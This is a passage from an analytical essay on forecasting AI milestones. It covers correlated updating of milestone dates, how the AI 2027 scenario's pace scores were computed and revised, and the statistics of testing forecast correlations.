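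On the 30-task networks, the updated simulation's typical error in completion time was 4.7 time units, compared with 9.6 without updates and 15.8 for the critical path method. Updating also roughly halved the simulation's error on the larger networks. The error measure includes the spread of the simulated dates as well as their distance from the truth, so part of the gain comes from narrower ranges. Measuring a task's duration is also bound to improve the estimate of it. The method revises each task only from its own data, so if it were applied to AI milestones and A arrived early, it would leave B's distribution unchanged, apart from ruling out dates that had already passed.

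### Scoring AI 2027 against events

AI Futures Project has compared its *AI 2027* scenario with events several times. In February, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The leading company's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. But scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by then.

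To revise a later date, the authors stretch the schedule:

revised date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

The scenario starts in April 2025, and coding is automated by about the start of 2027. In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that actual progress was roughly 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. At 75%, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and the full range gives dates from March to October 2027.

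The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because the August score left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Even a single measure can be hard to score. In February, METR's time horizon at 80% success was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one trajectory from the 2025 model, but at 0.66 times by the originally published trajectory, which contained an error.

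Stretching the whole schedule by one factor also assumes that whatever slowed progress so far will slow the rest equally, so that past and future delays have a correlation of 1. Suppose a forecaster otherwise trusts the scenario and thinks the logarithms of the elapsed and remaining times are equally uncertain, with a correlation of 0.6. Then only 60% of the slowdown carries over on the logarithmic scale, and the remaining work takes 1.19 times as long as planned instead of 1.33. The Automated Coder arrives in late June 2027 instead of around the start of August, or in early May if there is no correlation. The difference grows with the time left. For the scenario's events at the end of 2027, assuming a correlation of 1 instead of 0 adds seven months.

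In November, progress became less uniform across measures. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the amount by which AI speeds up AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario. In August, a closely related measure, how much AI speeds up software research, had been well behind the others. Applying a single pace to all measures can't represent some being ahead of the scenario while others are behind.

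### Whether the model or judgment moved the dates

The scenario was not the output of a simulation, so its score is weak evidence of whether the simulations were right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the timeline forecasts mainly set out the authors' reasoning, and that changing the scenario's dates to match them would have required too much rewriting. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace was still faster than Lifland's own model forecast, since it would bring coding automation well before December 2028, the model's median date for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone.

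The revisions mix new data with judgment. In its first update of 2026, the AI Futures Project added results for new AI models and used a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland also responded to measurements by shortening their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 respectively, though they used judgment to choose the new values. Kokotajlo's other large change was to reduce the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. He did this because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, and the model has no rule for turning that impression into a number.

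Both forecasters moved their median for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier, as much as they moved their median for the Automated Coder. A chain of tasks produces an equal shift even without correlation, because the second milestone follows the first. If reaching the first milestone early also implied faster progress afterward, the median for the second should have moved by more.

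In August, Brendan Halstead combined the model with judgment more explicitly. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030, which Halstead thought overconfident and reduced to 60%. Halstead then reweighted all the simulation runs to match the new distribution and used them to date the later milestone. The first date therefore came partly from judgment, but most of the dependence between the two dates came from the model. Halstead also changed the time between the milestones directly, capping it in some runs and setting a minimum of six months in a quarter of them.

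The November revision used the model, but outsiders cannot repeat much of the reasoning behind it because Anthropic redacted METR's most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. thezvi argues that many people who moved their dates after the report were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace. If so, some of the change came from evidence available to the forecasters months earlier.

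A forecaster can separate the two sources by publishing the revision rule in advance. In the example, the forecaster would state before year 3 that if A arrives in year 3 and B does not, B's expected date will be 4.6 years. Any other number published in year 3 would reflect new evidence or a change of mind, and the forecaster could explain which.

### Testing a correlation

Scoring milestones one at a time cannot test a correlation. Suppose two forecasters give the same distributions for A and B, but one assumes independence and the other a correlation of 0.6. Their original forecasts for each milestone always score equally well. The two forecasters differ only in the probability they gave to the pair of dates. If A arrives in year 3 and B in year 3.5, the correlated forecast gave that pair 1.6 times the probability density of the independent one. If B arrives in year 7 instead, the independent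 forecast gave the pair 3.6 times the density of the correlated one. Scoring the forecast for B that each person makes just after A arrives gives the same comparison.

One pair of milestones is weak evidence, so checking an expert's estimate of a 70% chance that B is late when A is requires collecting many resolved pairs and counting how often both milestones fall on the same side of their medians. About 37 pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing 70% from the 50% implied by independence, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.3 takes more than 100 pairs.

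Such pairs exist for short-term questions. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* analyzes a survey whose questions have resolved. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of AI companies by a factor of about two. These errors in opposite directions are slight evidence against a strong correlation between benchmark scores and revenue. No such record exists for more distant milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence until it arrives, and that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to those forecasts.

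The pairs also have to be independent of one another, and milestones that depend on the same input are not. If n forecasting errors have the same variance and every two of them have correlation r, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February score of *AI 2027* were about compute. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the seven would count as 1.1 observations. Averaging all 15 predictions separately gave a mean pace of 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category, which gave 58 to 66%. They did this because they consider compute less central to AI progress, but it also avoids counting one surprise seven times.

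The same caution applies when nearly everyone errs in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Many of these misses may have a single cause, such as reinforcement learning working better than expected. If so, they are good evidence about the present pace but weak evidence about how accurate forecasters will be over the next 18 months.

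Milestones that share an input are still useful for revising dates, because each arrival is evidence of how that input is developing. At a correlation of 0.6, one arrival reduces the standard deviation of B's date from 2 years to 1.6, and seven arrivals reduce it to 1.34. The standard deviation can't fall below 1.26 years, however many milestones arrive, because the rest of the uncertainty is specific to B.

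### When it is unclear whether a milestone has arrived

All these updates assume that people agree on what has happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten predictions made in January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the outcome more ambiguous.

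Suppose A is a milestone of this kind, and in year 3 there is an even chance that a reported success counts as A's arrival, while B hasn't arrived. At a correlation of 0.6, B's expected date is 4.6 years if A has arrived and 5.7 if it hasn't, so the forecaster should use the average, 5.2. The ambiguity halves the update. It also allows bias, because someone who already expects fast progress is more likely to count the success.

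Different definitions of a milestone can push the later dates in opposite directions. By one measure, METR's benchmark time horizon was on schedule in February. Naam argues that on real work inside OpenAI, the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. A forecaster who defined the milestone only as "AI can do week-long tasks" could move the next milestone's date earlier or later, depending on which tasks counted. The network should have separate milestones for benchmark tasks and real work, each with its own date and correlation with later milestones.
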